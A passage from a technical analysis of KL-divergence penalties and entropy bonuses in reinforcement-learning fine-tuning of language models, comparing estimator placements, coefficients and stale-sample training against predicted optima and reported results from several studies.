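Shah and colleagues tested all four forms on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, sampling five answers per problem and setting β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered.

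K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, more often with Llama. The stable runs scored about the same as training without a penalty. Both results fit the table of gradients, since K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference and K1 in the loss adds only noise.

Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. With either form, scores fell as β rose, and β = 0.05 gave the best results of the four coefficients. In a separate experiment, Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, with β = 0.1 and without any penalty. The run without a penalty scored highest.

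At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on every task. The table gives the average relative improvement.

| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In a further test at β = 0.1, the three forms with a correct gradient (K1 in the reward, K1 in both places and K3 in both places) beat K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues conclude that training should use a correct gradient by default. However, comparing the forms at the same β doesn't show whether K3 in the loss does worse because its gradient points in a worse direction or just because its gradient is larger. Comparing each form at its own best coefficient would help separate these explanations.

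### Training on stale samples

Large training runs often generate responses on some machines while others update the policy. This asynchronous training saves time, but the responses come from an older version of the policy than the current one. As a result, none of the four forms has a correct gradient for the divergence of whole responses.

Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model asynchronously on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to make a target number from given numbers. They used β = 0.005 and three limits on how far the sampling policy could lag behind the policy being trained. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, where K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss.

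The same kind of penalty therefore lowered scores with fresh samples but prevented failures with stale ones. This protection need not reduce performance much, since a correct penalty at β = 0.005 loses almost nothing at the optimum. It may not require a permanent penalty either, since Shah and colleagues note that regular reference resets can close the performance gap between training with and without the KL term.

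### Predicted and measured loss

With a reward of 0 or 1 and a correct KL penalty on whole responses, the soft optimum raises the log-odds of success by 1/β over the reference policy. Training with K3 in the loss settles at a different point. For a single decision, the gradient of the reward with respect to the log-odds is p(1−p) and that of the penalty is β(p−p0), where p is the policy's success rate and p0 is the reference's. Setting the two equal gives the success rates in the table.

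| β | From 50%, K1 in reward | From 50%, K3 in loss | From 10%, K1 in reward | From 10%, K3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Over 99.99% | 99.95% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 97.6% | Over 99.99% | 95.5% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.99% | 95.2% | 99.96% | 91.1% |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 87.2% | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.7% | 23.2% | 31.6% |

The low scores that Shah and colleagues report at β = 1 agree with this prediction. At that setting, a model that starts out solving a problem half the time can reach only about 70%, however long it trains. The formula also predicts a clear loss at β = 0.3 on problems that the starting model usually gets wrong.

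With K1 in the reward, the formula predicts almost no difference between β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 on any problem the model has a realistic chance of learning. Any advantage of the lower coefficient must therefore come from the training process. With only five samples per problem, correct answers to hard problems are rare, and a penalty that slows learning from them could lower the score without changing the optimum much.

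Putting K3 in the loss also hurts performance more when the answer can go wrong at more steps, because the penalty leaves some failures at each one. If the reference model gets a step right with probability q, the failure rate left at that step is about β(1−q). With β = 0.05 and 20 steps, each of which the reference gets right 90% of the time, the failures add up to about 10%. A correct penalty on the whole response would leave almost none. This could explain part of the advantage on mathematics that Shah and colleagues found when K1 was in the reward. It doesn't explain the gains in college science, which the reward never measured.

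At β = 0.001, the predicted drop in performance is tiny, about one percentage point even with K3 in the training loss and 100 such steps. The table compares predictions with measurements for the studies that state a coefficient, including the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, in which a rule checked the answers.

| Study | β | Rise in log-odds that a correct penalty allows | Measured effect |
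|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | 1 | 1 | Lowest scores of the four coefficients |
| Shah and colleagues, code | 0.1 | 10 | Below training without a penalty |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 0.05 | 20 | 8 points lower for the smaller model, 0.5 for the larger |
| Shah and colleagues, stale samples | 0.005 | 200 | Prevented instability |
| Han and colleagues, correctness only | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.6 points lower |
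| He and colleagues, second stage | 0.001 | 1,000 | Little further improvement |

The result from Han and colleagues fits the prediction. The results from He and colleagues, and from Ackermann and colleagues for the smaller model, are much worse than the soft optimum would be. Some of the difference may come from how each program scales the two terms.

GRPO usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which is at most about 0.5 for rewards of 0 and 1. This at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, so a nominal β of 0.001 acts like 0.0005 or less. He and colleagues used this division, which makes the strong effect of the KL penalty they observed harder to explain.

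Response length can have a far larger effect. The objective printed by Han and colleagues divides the reward term by the maximum response length, 4,096 tokens, but not the KL term. If the KL term were the divergence of the whole response, β = 0.001 would be equivalent to a coefficient of 4.1 and allow the log-odds of success to rise by only 0.24. Accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 69.2% to 84.5%, a log-odds increase of 0.89, so the program presumably averages the KL term over tokens as well. However, a reader can't determine the effective coefficient from the reported one.

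Scaling doesn't explain why the divergence fell almost to zero in He and colleagues' experiment. At the reference policy, the KL penalty's gradient is zero but the reward's is not, so the optimum must lie some distance away. With β = 0.001, the optimum should be far enough from the reference policy to obtain nearly all the available reward.

One possible reason is that a trained model moves much further from the reference than it needs to. If the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, solving it every time requires a divergence of only 4.6, for a penalty of 0.005. But these responses can exceed 10,000 tokens, and a change of style that adds 0.01 to the divergence at each token adds 100 over 10,000 tokens, for a penalty of 0.1. Training can reduce that penalty by undoing the changes, but the network may be unable to undo the useless ones without also losing useful ones.

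The design of the two stages may also have contributed. He and colleagues limit responses to about 8,000 tokens in the first stage and 16,000 in the second. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer scores zero, and in one such first stage about 40% of responses were initially cut off this way. Much of the early gain in reward came from writing shorter responses. Brevity matters less under the longer limit, so the policy can return towards the reference's longer style and lose less reward. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A test could record the divergence of whole responses alongside accuracy and repeat the second stage with K1 in the reward.

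### Entropy bonuses in language models

The general bound on the loss from an entropy bonus is very weak for language models. It is τT log|V|, where τ is the temperature, T is the number of tokens in the response, and |V| is the vocabulary size. For a response of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound is about 115,000τ, which is below 1, the largest possible loss, only when τ is below about 0.000009.

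Weights used in practice are far higher, so the bound guarantees nothing about them. He and colleagues continued training one of their 7-billion-parameter models with five fixed entropy weights. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, which happened sooner at higher weights.

A calculation for one token suggests why the range is so narrow. Suppose one token is right and each of 100,000 others would lower the chance of a correct final answer by d. Under a soft policy, the wrong tokens together take more than half the probability when d is below τ log 100,000, or 11.5τ. At τ = 0.001, this threshold is about 1.2 percentage points. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation at least halves it. A model can often recover from one odd token in a long response, so many positions could be below the threshold.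 As more tokens become random and success becomes less likely, each further error lowers the chance of success by less, so the randomness can spread.

He et al. similarly suggest that the instability arises because the bonus covers the whole vocabulary and may raise the probability of many unintended tokens. They also found that the right weight depends on the data. With a weight of 0.001 and all other settings the same, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

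Their remedy is to adjust the bonus's weight to steer entropy towards a target, as many versions of soft actor-critic do. The target is 0.2 per token, and the weight changes by 0.005 at each step. A single adjustment is larger than some of the fixed weights that caused collapse, but the bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target, so it switches off before the randomness can spread.

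The adaptive bonus helped most when training reused old samples. With four updates per batch of responses, entropy quickly fell to almost nothing and test scores stopped improving steadily. Adding the bonus prevented this and raised the scores, although entropy remained unstable. With one update per batch, entropy declined slowly even without a bonus. After 2,700 steps, the model trained this way without a bonus scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on a programming benchmark, an average of 57.7%. He and colleagues trained their released 7-billion-parameter model with the adaptive bonus, and it averaged 57.5% on the same tests. The two runs also differed in other ways, but there is no evidence here that the bonus raised or lowered the final score much when samples were fresh.

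Open-Reasoner-Zero also trained stably without an entropy bonus, using one policy update per batch. Han and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an added term that rewarded confident answers, which on average acts as a negative entropy bonus. Accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 69.1% when they rewarded correctness alone. When they rewarded confidence alone, accuracy was only 55.5%, little better than the untrained model's 53.0%. Low entropy therefore did no visible harm over 500 steps as long as correctness was also rewarded, though the loss of variety might have done more harm in a longer run.

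Other changes can keep entropy up without altering the objective. PPO and GRPO stop pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, usually 20%, in one round of updates. A token at 1% can gain only about 0.2 percentage points per round, while a common token can gain far more. DAPO raises this upper limit so that rare tokens can grow faster. He et al. found that a suitable limit slowed the loss of entropy and improved test scores. Raising the limit affects only the path of training, so unlike an entropy bonus with a fixed weight, it adds no permanent reward for randomness.
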